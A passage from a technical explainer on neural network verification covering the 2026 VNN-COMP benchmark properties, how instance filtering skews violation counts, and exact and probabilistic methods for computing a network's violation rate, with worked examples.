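  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The "equal-to" line means that both declarations refer to the same model file. With exact arithmetic the answer is unsat, because going from X to U can only raise x1 + x2 − 1, and a ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases.

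A verifier that bounds each copy separately cannot find this proof. Both outputs range from 0 to 1, so the separate bounds don't rule out Y being 1 while V is 0. The verifier has to track how the two inputs are related as it works through the layers. PyRAT's developers attribute its ability to handle the new queries to their method of tracking such relations. Before version 2.0, authors had to merge the two copies into one ONNX file, and Roy and colleagues point out that this prevented verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies.

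The declaration "isomorphic-to" covers two networks with the same structure but different weights. It can be used to check whether a network still gives nearly the same outputs after retraining, or after quantisation, which stores its weights with fewer bits. A counterexample is then a single input on which the two networks' outputs differ by more than a stated margin.

The monotonic and isomorphic variants of ACAS Xu apply these ideas, with 50 instances each. Ladner and colleagues publish results for them but no descriptions, so the exact regions and margins have to come from the files. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 monotonic instances. This is not very surprising, because the networks learned to imitate a lookup table and were not trained to be monotonic, and a single pair of inputs with a tiny drop in the output is enough for a counterexample. On the isomorphic benchmark,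 α,β-CROWN proved 46 instances and found counterexamples for the other four.

The violation rate of a monotonicity property would be a share of all pairs of inputs, so one cannot compare it with a share of single inputs.

### The kinds of property in the 2026 benchmarks

The 2026 competition had 3,373 instances in 24 regular benchmarks and 245 in six extended ones. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. An overview in the same report places seven of the regular benchmarks, including ViT, ml4acopf and LSNC-ReLU, in the extended track, but the published results use the division given here. The regular track has grown since 2025, when the competition had 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

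#### Local robustness

This is the most common kind. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two image classifiers with 100 classes, and ViT has two small vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Both benchmarks use colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 input values. In ViT, each value may change by 1/255 of the full range. If one colour value of a pixel is 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the input region allows it to be anything from 119 to 121, and the other 3,071 values may change by the same amount. ViT has ten classes, so the query has nine alternatives.

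Other benchmarks vary what can change or what has to stay the same. In MetaRoom, the limits on each pixel come from tiny movements of a camera. In VGGNet16, the changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. In the object-detection benchmark Yolo, at least one predicted box must still identify the object.

#### Output ranges and monotonicity

NN4Sys includes networks that serve as database indexes, predicting where a record is stored. Suppose the records for customers 1,000 to 1,010 are in positions 500 to 510, and the database can tolerate an error of ten positions. The property is that every customer number in this range gives a prediction between 490 and 520. Its negation is an "or" of two conditions, that the prediction is below 490 or that it is above 520. Other NN4Sys networks estimate how many rows a database query will return or choose the quality of a video stream,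 and some of their specifications require monotonicity across two inputs.

Collins RUL comes from the aerospace company Collins. Its networks take a series of sensor readings from an aircraft component and predict the component's remaining useful life. Some properties are "if-then" rules, which require the prediction to fall in an expected range when the inputs are in certain ranges. Others require robustness to changes of 5 to 40 per cent in 2 to 16 of the inputs.

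The monotonicity properties in Collins RUL are local: they compare the outputs at shifted inputs with the output at one given point. A local property needs only one copy of the network, because the output at the given point is a known number. For example, the small network outputs 0.3 at the point (0.6, 0.7). To check that raising the first input by up to 0.2 from there never lowers the output, we can let X0 range from 0.6 to 0.8, fix X1 at 0.7 and look for an output below 0.3.

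#### Physical constraints

In ml4acopf, the inputs are the electrical loads on the grid, and each region surrounds a set of loads for which a valid solution exists. Power must balance at each node, each line must stay within its capacity, and generators and voltages must stay within their limits. Suppose the network predicts that a node has 20 megawatts left over after local demand, but that the lines carry away only 18. The balance is then off by 2 megawatts. The attached layers compute this figure, and the query is whether any loads in the region push it above a set tolerance. The property allows small violations of physics, so an unsat answer means only that the worst violation is within the tolerance.

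#### Conditions over a state space

LSNC-ReLU concerns a network that controls a simulated drone. To show that the drone settles into its target state, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number that is smallest at the target. If every step lowers V, the state must approach the target. For example, suppose the state is a single number x, the target is 0, V(x) = |x|, and the controller halves x at each step. V then falls from every state except 0, such as from 0.8 to 0.4 when x starts at 0.8. If the controller instead changed x to −1.2·x, V would rise from 0.8 to 0.96, so x = 0.8 would be a counterexample.

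The benchmark combines the controller, the Lyapunov function V and a small network that approximates the drone's motion. Each instance covers the ring of states where V lies between two randomly chosen values. This ring is usually not a box, so the query has to express the limits on V as conditions on a value the network computes. These properties apply to a whole region of states rather than the surroundings of one example. The cersyve benchmark also does this, covering an entire bounded state space.

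#### Regions around sentence embeddings

safeNLP applies verification to text. One of its two classifiers has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into an embedding, which here is a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's authors altered each sentence by changing characters and words and by rephrasing it, computed the embeddings of all the versions, and took the smallest box that contains them. The property is that every point in the box gets the same class as the original sentence.

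If embeddings had two numbers instead of 30, three versions of "Are you a robot?" might have the embeddings (0.20, 0.50), (0.30, 0.40) and (0.25, 0.70). The box runs from 0.20 to 0.30 in the first number and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the second. It includes the corner (0.30, 0.70), which is not the embedding of any of the three versions and may not be the embedding of any sentence. In 30 dimensions the box has about a billion corners. A counterexample in safeNLP therefore does not show that the classifier gets a real sentence wrong, although a proof does cover every version used to build the box.

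### How the choice of instances shapes the counts

The share of violated instances differs enormously between benchmarks. These are the answers of α,β-CROWN in 2026:

| Benchmark | Property | Instances | Proven | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | local robustness | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | local robustness | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | local robustness | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
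| NN4Sys | output range, monotonicity | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins RUL | robustness, monotonicity, if-then | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | output range | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| ml4acopf | physical constraints | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Lyapunov condition | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| safeNLP | region around embeddings | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| TLLVerifyBench | output limit | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
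| Relusplitter | taken from older benchmarks | 120 | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | monotonicity | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | comparison of two networks | 50 | 46 | 4 | 0 |

Much of these differences depends on which instances the authors kept. The kind of property does not explain them, since the first three rows are all local robustness and their shares range from zero to 80 per cent.

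The ViT benchmark excludes every image for which PGD found a counterexample, using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. It also excludes images for which simple bound propagation already gave a proof. The remaining instances are hard to prove or disprove, and no tool found a counterexample in any of them. Because of this filtering, the zero in the table is weak evidence of how robust the two transformers are on ordinary images.

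Such filtering also makes it harder to catch an unsound verifier. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the competition penalises a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the instances where that was likely. They acknowledge that this version of ViT may fail to reveal soundness problems. On two other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples.

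The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that simple bound propagation could prove, but around 18 per cent of its instances have known counterexamples, which were kept to catch unsound tools. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 33 of the 200 instances, or 16.5 per cent, close to the proportion included. SuperSimple, the entry without splitting, found all 33 counterexamples but proved no instances, which also shows the effect of the filter. It proved far fewer instances over the whole competition partly because benchmarks had been filtered to remove what simple methods can prove.

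The region sizes and tolerance in ml4acopf were adjusted until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded. As expected, SuperSimple's PGD search found no violations, but α,β-CROWN found six.

Robustness benchmarks commonly leave out images that the network already misclassifies. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, notes this for the 2022 competition. Such an image is a counterexample even unaltered, so this rule removes the most obvious violations.

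Even without any filter, the allowed change has to suit the network. König tested 2,500 instances on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 2,500 on networks for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), all with ReLU activations and the same allowed change of 0.012 per pixel. Among the instances that at least one GPU-based verifier solved, 128 of 2,308 (about 6 per cent) were violated for the digits and 2,262 of 2,364 (about 96 per cent) for the photographs. Allowing larger changes to the digits and smaller changes to the photographs could give a more even mix.

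The intended mix of violated and satisfied properties can differ from the actual one, as it does in TLLVerifyBench. Its networks have two inputs and one output, and each property requires the output to lie above or below a random number, with the direction also chosen at random. The number is meant to fall inside the network's output range about half the time, in which case a counterexample exists for either direction. When the number lies outside the range, a counterexample exists for only one direction. The expected share of violated instances is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent, and the scheme is described as favouring problems with counterexamples. But only 12 of the 32 instances in 2026 were violated, instead of the expected 24. If the instances were independent, chance would hardly ever produce so large a gap, so the procedure probably does not work quite as intended.

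Relusplitter changes how hard an instance is while leaving its answer alone. It takes an existing network and property and builds a new network that computes the same function but has fewer stable ReLUs, meaning ReLUs that are always active or always inactive over the input region. One can see how this is possible from an identity that holds for every z and t:

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t

Suppose both inputs of the small network lie between 0.6 and 0.9. Then z = x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the ReLU is always active and a verifier has no cases to split. Replacing z inside the ReLU with the right-hand side of the identity, with t = 0.5, doesn't change the network's output for any input. But it adds two ReLUs, each active in one part of the region and inactive in the other.

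The results fit this account. SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples in the Relusplitter benchmark, since PGD searches using the function the network computes, which has not changed, but it proved only 28 of the 96 instances that α,β-CROWN proved.

The same construction inflates counts. The benchmark has 20 specifications, 104 networks and 120 instances, which would fit 20 original instances on four networks, plus five altered versions of each instance. If the benchmark was built this way, the 24 violated instances come from about four separate violations, each counted six times.

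The share of violated instances in a benchmark, or in a whole competition, depends partly on design choices, which can affect it even if nobody intends them to. For example, safeNLP has 1,080 instances because that is how many 20-second time limits fit into six hours. Of the 1,182 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found in the regular track, 662 were in safeNLP. The verifier found counterexamples for 35 per cent of the regular instances with safeNLP included, and 23 per cent without it. A change in the share from one year to the next therefore need not mean that networks have become more or less safe.

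## The violation rate and its exact computation

The ACAS Xu networks N4,9 and N5,8 both violate property 2, so each adds one to the number of violated instances, but N5,8 violates it over a much larger part of the input region. The violation rate measures this difference as the percentage of the input region taken up by violating inputs. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) reports a violation rate of 0.15 per cent for N4,9 and 2.2 per cent for N5,8.

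### Definition

For a network N and a property with precondition P and postcondition Q, the set of violating inputs is

Γ = {x : P(x) and not Q(N(x))}.

A verifier decides whether Γ is empty. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari and colleagues ask how many inputs Γ contains (# is the usual sign for a counting problem). They then divide by the number of inputs in the region:

violation rate = |Γ| / |{x : P(x)}|.

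Their example is a network with two inputs, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Of the 10,201 possible inputs, 8,951 violate the property, so the rate is 87.7 per cent. This is the probability that one of these inputs, picked uniformly at random, violates the property.

The violation rate is slightly older than the name for the problem of computing it. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the first attempt to compute it to an earlier tool, ProVe, which overestimates the unsafe part of the region and returns that estimate as a fraction of the whole region.

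### Grid points and volume

Counting violations gives a rate only when the set of inputs is finite. Suppose the network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) must output at most 0.5 on the unit square. The inputs that violate this requirement fill the triangle where x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5. Both the triangle and the square contain infinitely many points, so dividing one count by the other doesn't give a rate.

One solution is to measure area instead of counting points, or volume when there are more than two inputs. The triangle has two sides of length 0.5 that meet at a right angle, so its area is 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125. The square has area 1, so the violation rate is 12.5 per cent. A flat box, such as that of ACAS Xu property 4, has no volume in five dimensions, so one has to measure its volume in the four inputs that vary.

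The other solution is to allow only the points of a grid. With a step of 0.1, each input has 11 possible values and the grid has 121 points. Five of them have x1 + x2 = 1.6, four have 1.7, and so on down to one with 2.0, which makes 15 violating points. Six points lie on the boundary, where x1 + x2 = 1.5 and the output is 0.5. The property allows an output of 0.5, so these points are safe, but they would count as violations if the property required an output below 0.5.

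| Step | Grid points | Violating, without boundary | Rate | Violating, with boundary | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 15 | 12.40% | 21 | 17.36% |
| 0.01 | 10,201 | 1,275 | 12.50% | 1,326 | 13.00% |
| 0.001 | 1,002,001 | 125,250 | 12.50% | 125,751 | 12.55% |

Both rates approach 12.5 per cent as the grid gets finer, because the boundary is a line, which has no area. This is usual, but ReLU networks also have flat pieces, where the output is constant. The small network outputs exactly 0 on half of the square, so the property "the output is at least 0" has a violation rate of zero, while "the output is above 0" has a rate of 50 per cent. This difference remains however fine the grid is.

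Marzari and colleagues assume a grid in their analysis and argue that this is no limitation in practice, because the grid can be as fine as the machine's decimal precision allows. The violation rate depends on the grid being evenly spaced. Floating-point numbers lie much closer together near zero, and fewer than one in a hundred of the 32-bit numbers from 0 to 1 are above 0.5. Counting every pair of these numbers as one input would lower the small network's violation rate from 12.5 per cent to about 0.003 per cent.

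A count of violating points also means little unless the reader knows the grid, whereas a percentage can be understood without it. For the ACAS Xu network N2,7 and property 2, the same paper derives "at least 23547 violation points" from a lower bound of 2.35 per cent on the rate and a step of 0.001. But 23,547 is 2.35 per cent of 1,001², which is the number of points in a grid over two inputs, and the network has five. A grid with 1,001 values for each of five inputs has about 10^15 points, and 2.35 per cent of those would be about 24 trillion.

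### The exact algorithm

The exact algorithm needs only an ordinary verifier, which it calls up to twice for each box. The first call uses the negated postcondition to search for a violating input. If it returns unsat, the whole box is safe and adds nothing to the total. If it returns sat, a second call uses the original postcondition to search for a safe input. If this call returns unsat, every input in the box violates the property, so the algorithm adds the whole box to the total. If both calls return sat, the box contains both safe and violating inputs, so the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half.

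On a grid, this procedure always ends, because a box eventually contains a single point. The verifier has to be complete. Marzari and colleagues warn that the final count may be too high if the verifier cannot decide some boxes.

This example applies the algorithm to the small network, using area instead of grid points and ignoring single points on the boundary. The square contains both (0.9, 0.8), which violates the property, and (0, 0), which doesn't, so the algorithm cuts it at x1 = 0.5. In the left half, x1 + x2 is at most 1.5, so that half is safe. The right half is mixed, so the algorithm cuts it at x2 = 0.5, and the lower part is safe too. Only the upper right quarter of the square, with an area of 0.25, remains undecided.

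The algorithm next cuts this quarter at x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.75. The lower left piece is safe, since x1 + x2 is at most 1.5 there. In the upper right piece the sum is at least 1.5, so the piece is unsafe apart from its corner (0.75, 0.75), and the algorithm adds its area of 0.0625. The boundary runs diagonally through the other two pieces, as it did through the quarter, so the algorithm must cut each of them again.

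After n rounds there are 2^n undecided squares with a total area of 0.25 × 2^-n. The unsafe squares found so far give a lower limit on the rate, and adding the undecided ones gives an upper limit:

0.125 × (1 − 2^-n) ≤ violation rate ≤ 0.125 × (1 + 2^-n).

| Rounds | Undecided squares | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0938 | 0.1563 |
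| 3 | 8 | 0.1094 | 0.1406 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1249 | 0.1251 |

The limits approach 0.125 but never meet, because no finite set of squares exactly fills a triangle. For continuous inputs, an "exact" count made by splitting boxes is therefore usually exact only down to some smallest box size.

In the example, large safe or unsafe areas are decided early, and almost all the later boxes lie along the boundary. With two inputs, halving the uncertainty doubles the number of undecided boxes. With five inputs and a slanted boundary, each round of cuts along every input multiplies that number by about 16, so ten rounds leave around a trillion boxes, compared with 1,024 for two inputs.

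### Why counting is harder than finding one violation

Counting violations requires checking the whole region, while a verifier can stop at the first counterexample. Problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has form the complexity class #P. Marzari and colleagues prove that #DNN-Verification is among the hardest of these (#P-complete), so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P.

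The proof reuses the translation of 3-SAT into a network, but for counting, the translation must also preserve the number of solutions. If it turned one satisfying assignment into three violating inputs and another into five, knowing the number of violations would not be enough to determine the number of assignments.

A formula with two clauses shows how this works:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c)

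Each clause is false for just one of the eight assignments. The first fails when a and b are false and c is true, and the second when a is true and b and c are false. The other six assignments satisfy the formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the corresponding network is

M(a, b, c) = 2 − ReLU(c − a − b) − ReLU(a − b − c).

Each ReLU outputs 1 for the assignment that makes its clause false and 0 for the other seven, so M equals 2 exactly when both clauses are true. If the property requires an output below 2, the violating inputs are the six satisfying assignments, and the violation rate is 6/8. Counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula is #P-complete, so counting violating inputs is at least as hard. The example needs only one layer of ReLUs because the weights encode the negations. Sälzer and Lange use the same method to need only one layer.

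Inputs correspond to assignments only when each input is 0 or 1. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), M is also 2, but this point corresponds to no assignment. Marzari and colleagues suggest that a finer grid can relax the restriction, but this has the same problem that Sälzer and Lange found in the original proof, whose method for excluding such points does not exclude them.

A different construction fixes the argument and extends it to volumes. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is the distance from x to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Suppose an input violates the property if this distance is at most 0.1 for all three variables and M is at least 1.8. The violating inputs then form six cubes with sides of 0.1, one at each satisfying corner, with a total volume of 6 × 0.001 = 0.006. Anyone who can compute this volume can therefore count the satisfying assignments by dividing it by 0.001. Longer formulas need a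 margin smaller than 0.1, but the argument is the same.

Approximation can be hard too. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) points out that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a count within a constant factor unless P = NP. An answer within a factor of, say, ten must be 0 when there are no violations and above 0 when there is even one, so it would also settle the verifier's yes-or-no question. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point is much easier, for instance by sampling, because the estimate doesn't have to distinguish a tiny rate from zero.

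### From four hours to no answer

Marzari and colleagues timed the exact algorithm on a desktop computer, using an existing branch-and-bound program as the verifier. Their test networks had two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, and every input ranged from 0 to 1. For three networks with two inputs, the count took 234, 196 and 210 minutes and gave violation rates of 20.78, 55.22 and 68.05 per cent. The network with the lowest rate took the longest, which makes sense if the algorithm spends most of its time along the boundary between safe and violating inputs. The algorithm gave no answer within 24 hours for any of the three networks with five inputs, a network with ten inputs, or any of the ACAS Xu networks tested.

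With two inputs, it is much simpler to evaluate the network at every point on a grid. A grid with a step of 0.001 has about a million points, and one evaluation of such a network takes about 1,100 multiplications, so an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. The box-splitting algorithm is worth using only when the result has to cover the values between the grid points, or when the grid is too large to enumerate.

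Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compared the speed of enumeration with that of their own box-splitting method. They used census data with variables such as age and weekly working hours, which take only whole-number or category values, so they did not have to impose a grid. One variable gave two possible inputs, four gave 38,000 and eight gave 2.4 billion. Enumeration was faster with up to three variables and slower from four onwards.

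The later counter by Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli makes each box cheaper. Instead of calling a verifier twice, it runs bound propagation once and compares the resulting output range with the forbidden outputs. If the range lies entirely inside them, the box is unsafe. If the two don't overlap, the box is safe, and otherwise the program splits it. A graphics processor handles all the boxes at one level of splitting together. The program finished on seven networks for which a plain version, without the parallel computing or the tighter bounds, ran out of time after 24 hours:

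| Network | Inputs | Violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu N4,3, property 2 | 5 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| ACAS Xu N4,9, property 2 | 5 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| ACAS Xu N5,8, property 2 | 5 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |
| Robot navigation, model 1 | 9 | 27.98% | 3 h 46 min |
| Robot navigation, model 2 | 9 | 20.88% | 4 h 20 min |
| Robot navigation, model 3 | 9 | 25.62% | 3 h 12 min |
| Robot navigation, larger model | 13 | 22.13% | 5 h 41 min |

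The robot networks have more inputs than the ACAS Xu networks but mostly took less time, so the number of inputs clearly isn't all that matters. The robot networks are much smaller. The three with nine inputs have two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs, while the ACAS Xu networks have six layers of 50.

If no box is decided early, halving each of five inputs 12 times produces 2^60 boxes, or about 10^18. The paper instead counts 5 × 2^12 = 20,480 boxes, which gives its estimate of about 28 hours at five seconds per box. The program can finish only because it decides most of the region long before making all those splits. It must also stop at some resolution, so the rates in the table should probably be read as correct to about the digits shown. For the three ACAS Xu networks, Boetius and colleagues independently computed guaranteed lower and upper limits with different software, and all three rates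 lie between them.

### What the uniform measure assumes

Marzari and colleagues propose using the violation rate to estimate the probability of an unsafe action. This estimate works if every input in the region is equally likely, but real inputs seldom are.

In the small network, the chance of a violation can depend heavily on how the inputs are distributed. If high inputs are more common than low ones, so that each input x independently has probability density 2x instead of 1, the chance that x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5 is about 34 per cent. If low inputs are more common, with density 2(1 − x), it is about 1 per cent. The violation rate is 12.5 per cent in both cases, because the network and its violating triangle are the same.

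If the input distribution is known, the algorithm adds the probability of each unsafe box instead of its volume. For example, if the two inputs are independent and each has density 2x, the square from 0.75 to 1 in both inputs has a probability of (1 − 0.75²)², or about 0.19, though its area is only 0.0625. Boetius and colleagues do this for any distribution that has a formula for the probability of a box. For correlated normal variables, which have no such formula, they start with independent ones and add a linear layer in front of the network to correlate them. Finding the right distribution is usually the hard part. For ACAS Xu, one would have to know how often aircraft meet at each combination of distance, angle and speed.

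Whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates used to describe the input, though not on their units. ACAS Xu gives the intruder's position as a distance and an angle, and a uniform distribution over these two numbers isn't uniform over the plane. In property 7, the distance runs from 0 to 60,760 feet. A uniform distribution over distance and angle puts the intruder within 6,076 feet of the ownship a tenth of the time, whereas a uniform distribution over the disc around the ownship does so only a hundredth of the time. Violations at short range therefore count for more than they would if intruders were spread evenly over the plane. The effect is small in property 2, because all the distances lie between about 55,948 and 60,760 feet, so the weights at the two ends differ by only 9 per cent.

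The violation rate also depends on the choice of box. The small network has a rate of 12.5 per cent on the unit square, 50 per cent on its upper right quarter, and about 3 per cent on the larger square from −1 to 1, although the triangle of violations is the same in all three cases. Rates from different boxes can't be added. To combine the rates of boxes that do not overlap, one averages them, weighting each by the volume of its box. For example, a quarter of the unit square at 50 per cent and three quarters at zero give 12.5 per cent. The two boxes of ACAS Xu property 6 have the same volume, so a plain average of their rates is enough. The region of property 2 takes up only about one five-thousandth of the whole input range, so N5,8's rate of 2.2 per cent corresponds to between four and five inputs in a million over that range.

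A rate of zero doesn't prove that a property holds, either. If the small network's output had to stay below 1, the only violating input would be the corner (1, 1). A verifier would correctly answer sat, but the violation rate would be zero because a single point has no area. This can happen only when the negated postcondition includes equality, as it does in property 2. If a violation means strictly exceeding a limit, a continuous network also violates the property at inputs close to any counterexample. The violating volume is then above zero, though it may be too small to show up in a rounded percentage.

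A grid can miss a whole region of violations. Suppose the small network's output must not lie between 0.52 and 0.58. On the grid with a step of 0.1, every output is a multiple of 0.1, so the grid count finds no violations, but the inputs that violate the property cover 2.7 per cent of the square.

### Ranking networks that all fail

The rate is most useful for comparing several networks on the same property and the same box when a verifier returns sat for all of them. The robot models in the table, for example, take as inputs distance readings from a laser scanner and the direction and distance of the goal, and the property forbids driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead. All three models with nine inputs violate the property, but model 2 has the lowest rate, 20.88 per cent, which is a reason to choose it over the other two.

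The ranking can still depend on the uniform measure. A second small network might violate its property only where x1 + x2 is below 0.4. Its rate would be 8 per cent, so it would look better than the first network with 12.5 per cent. But if low inputs are more common, with density 2(1 − x) as before, the second network fails about 24 per cent of the time and the first about 1 per cent. The robot's region has a similar weakness, because the readings straight ahead vary independently in the box, although neighbouring laser beams often hit the same obstacle.

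A ranking by violation rate cannot be used to select one ACAS Xu network, because the system needs all 45. A higher rate could at most suggest which network to retrain first, and even then the seriousness of the violations may matter more than the share of the input box they occupy.

Marzari and colleagues also suggest lowering the rate during training and blocking unsafe actions while the system runs. Blocking requires knowing where the violating inputs are, which the rate alone doesn't show.

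## Estimates and bounds for the violation rate

Even the fastest exact computation for an ACAS Xu network took more than four and a half hours, but many uses of the violation rate need only an interval. For example, if one network's rate is between 1 and 2 per cent and another's is above 3 per cent, that is enough to tell which is lower. Some methods compute an interval that is certain to contain the rate, while others compute one that has a small, known chance of not containing it.

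### Random sampling

The simplest method draws n random points from the input region, runs the network on each and reports the share that violates the property. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the chance of a large error:

probability that the estimate is off by ε or more ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

For an error of one percentage point, ε is 0.01. To keep the chance of a larger error below 1 per cent, 2 · exp(−0.0002 · n) must be at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln(200) / 0.0002, or about 26,500. This holds for any network, however many inputs it has. One evaluation of an ACAS Xu network takes about 13,000 multiplications, so an ordinary computer can process all the samples in about a second. An error ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many samples.

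The bound is much tighter if none of the samples violates the property. With a violation rate of p, the chance that n samples contain no violations is (1 − p)^n. This is below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n, so n samples without a violation give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. For 26,500 such samples, the limit is about 0.011 per cent.

Sampling can easily miss rare violations. Suppose the small network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) must output at most 0.999 on the unit square. The violating inputs form a triangle at the corner (1, 1) that covers one two-millionth of the square. A run of 26,500 samples has about a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting it, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take six million samples. PGD finds the triangle from any starting point where the ReLU is active, because following the gradient leads to the corner.

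Measuring a small rate takes even more samples than detecting it. Estimating a rate p to within a tenth of its value, with 99 per cent confidence, takes roughly 660/p samples. That is about 440,000 for ACAS Xu network N4,9, whose violation rate for property 2 is 0.15 per cent, and 1.3 billion for the tiny triangle.

### Counting in binarised networks

Exact counting is easier for binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, because they have finitely many possible inputs and are already logical formulas. Take a single neuron that outputs +1 if x1 + x2 + x3 is positive and −1 otherwise, and suppose the property requires an output of −1 whenever x1 is +1. Four inputs satisfy the precondition. The neuron outputs +1 for three of them, all except the one where x2 and x3 are both −1, so the violation rate is 75 per cent.

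Marzari and colleagues cite work on such networks by Baluta and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2021) as forerunners of their own. Boetius and colleagues class the 2019 method, which is not exact, as "probably sound", meaning that its result is valid only with a chosen probability. The 2021 method, BDD4BNN, uses binary decision diagrams, which test one input variable at a time and merge branches that lead to the same results. This lets a program count the inputs that reach each outcome without listing them.

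These counts do not apply to ordinary networks. Converting a network's weights to +1 and −1 changes its outputs, so the binarised version can violate a property on different inputs than the original network does.

### CountingProVe

Marzari and colleagues took a method for counting the solutions of logical formulas and adapted it to ordinary networks. Their algorithm, CountingProVe, repeatedly cuts the input region down to a small box, counts the violations there and scales the result up.

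A run starts by sampling violating points from the whole region. It takes one input, finds the median of its values among those points, and cuts the region there, so that about half of the violations lie on each side. Then it chooses a side at random, with equal chances, and discards the other. The next cut uses the next input. After s cuts, the run computes the exact violation rate in the remaining box, called the leaf. Each cut has roughly halved the violations, so the run multiplies by 2^s. It also divides by 2^β, where β is a small safety margin:

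estimate = 2^(s − β) × violation rate in the leaf × leaf's share of the region's volume.

The algorithm makes t runs and returns the smallest estimate as a lower bound for the violation rate.

On the small network with an output limit of 0.5, the violating triangle covers 12.5 per cent of the unit square. The median of x1 within the triangle is about 0.854. Cutting the square at this value leaves violations covering 6.25 per cent of it on each side, so doubling the violating area on whichever side the run keeps gives 12.5 per cent. With β = 0.02, the estimate is 12.3 per cent.

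Now suppose the samples are poor and the cut is at 0.75 instead. Violations on the left side cover 3.125 per cent of the square, and those on the right cover 9.375 per cent. Before the safety margin, the estimate is 6.25 per cent if the run keeps the left side and 18.75 per cent if it keeps the right. These estimates still average to the true rate of 12.5 per cent. Over many runs, the smallest estimate will almost certainly be 6.25 per cent, which is a correct but loose lower bound.

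CountingProVe computes a lower bound for the safe inputs' share of the region in the same way, then subtracts it from 100 per cent to get an upper bound for the violation rate.

### Why the lower bound is probably correct

The proof works for any choice of cuts. A violating point stays in the box only if the random choice keeps the side containing it at all s cuts, which has probability 2^−s. On average, the leaf therefore contains 2^−s of the total violating volume. Multiplying by 2^s restores the total, so the average estimate is the true rate times 2^−β.

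The next step uses Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity has at most a 1/k chance of exceeding k times its average. An estimate is above the true rate only if it exceeds 2^β times its average, so the chance of an overestimate is at most 2^−β. With the paper's β of 0.02, this bound is 98.6 per cent, so a single run gives almost no guarantee against overestimating.

The smallest of t estimates is too high only if all of them are. Because the runs are independent, the chance of this is at most 2^(−βt). The paper uses 350 runs, so βt = 7 and the chance of an incorrect lower bound is at most 1/128, or 0.8 per cent.

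The upper bound has the same guarantee. The interval is wrong if either bound is wrong, and the two chances of error can add up to 2/128. The proof therefore guarantees that the interval is correct with a probability of at least 98.4 per cent, not the 1 − 2^(−βt), or 99.2 per cent, that Marzari and colleagues claim. With 383 runs for each bound instead of 350, the guarantee would be 99 per cent. The difference matters little in practice, because Markov's inequality greatly overstates the chance of error when the cuts are good.

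The proof also assumes that the count in the leaf is exact. The experiments used the program ProVe for these counts, so a lower bound could be too high if ProVe overestimated them. As a check, the team replaced ProVe with other verifiers on two test networks and got identical intervals.

The choice of β and t is a trade-off between precision and running time. On a test network with two inputs and an exact rate of 55.22 per cent, β = 0.02 with 350 runs gave an interval from 54.13 to 57.5 per cent in 34 minutes. With β = 1.5, five runs were enough for the same confidence and took 32 seconds, but the interval ran from 19.39 to 84.35 per cent. The lower bound is close to 55.22 / 2^1.5 = 19.5, so nearly all of the error in that bound comes from the safety margin.

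CountingProVe can handle larger problems than the exact algorithm. It took about two hours for each of the networks with five inputs and five hours for the network with ten. The exact algorithm had not finished on any of these networks within 24 hours.

### Intervals for ACAS Xu property 2

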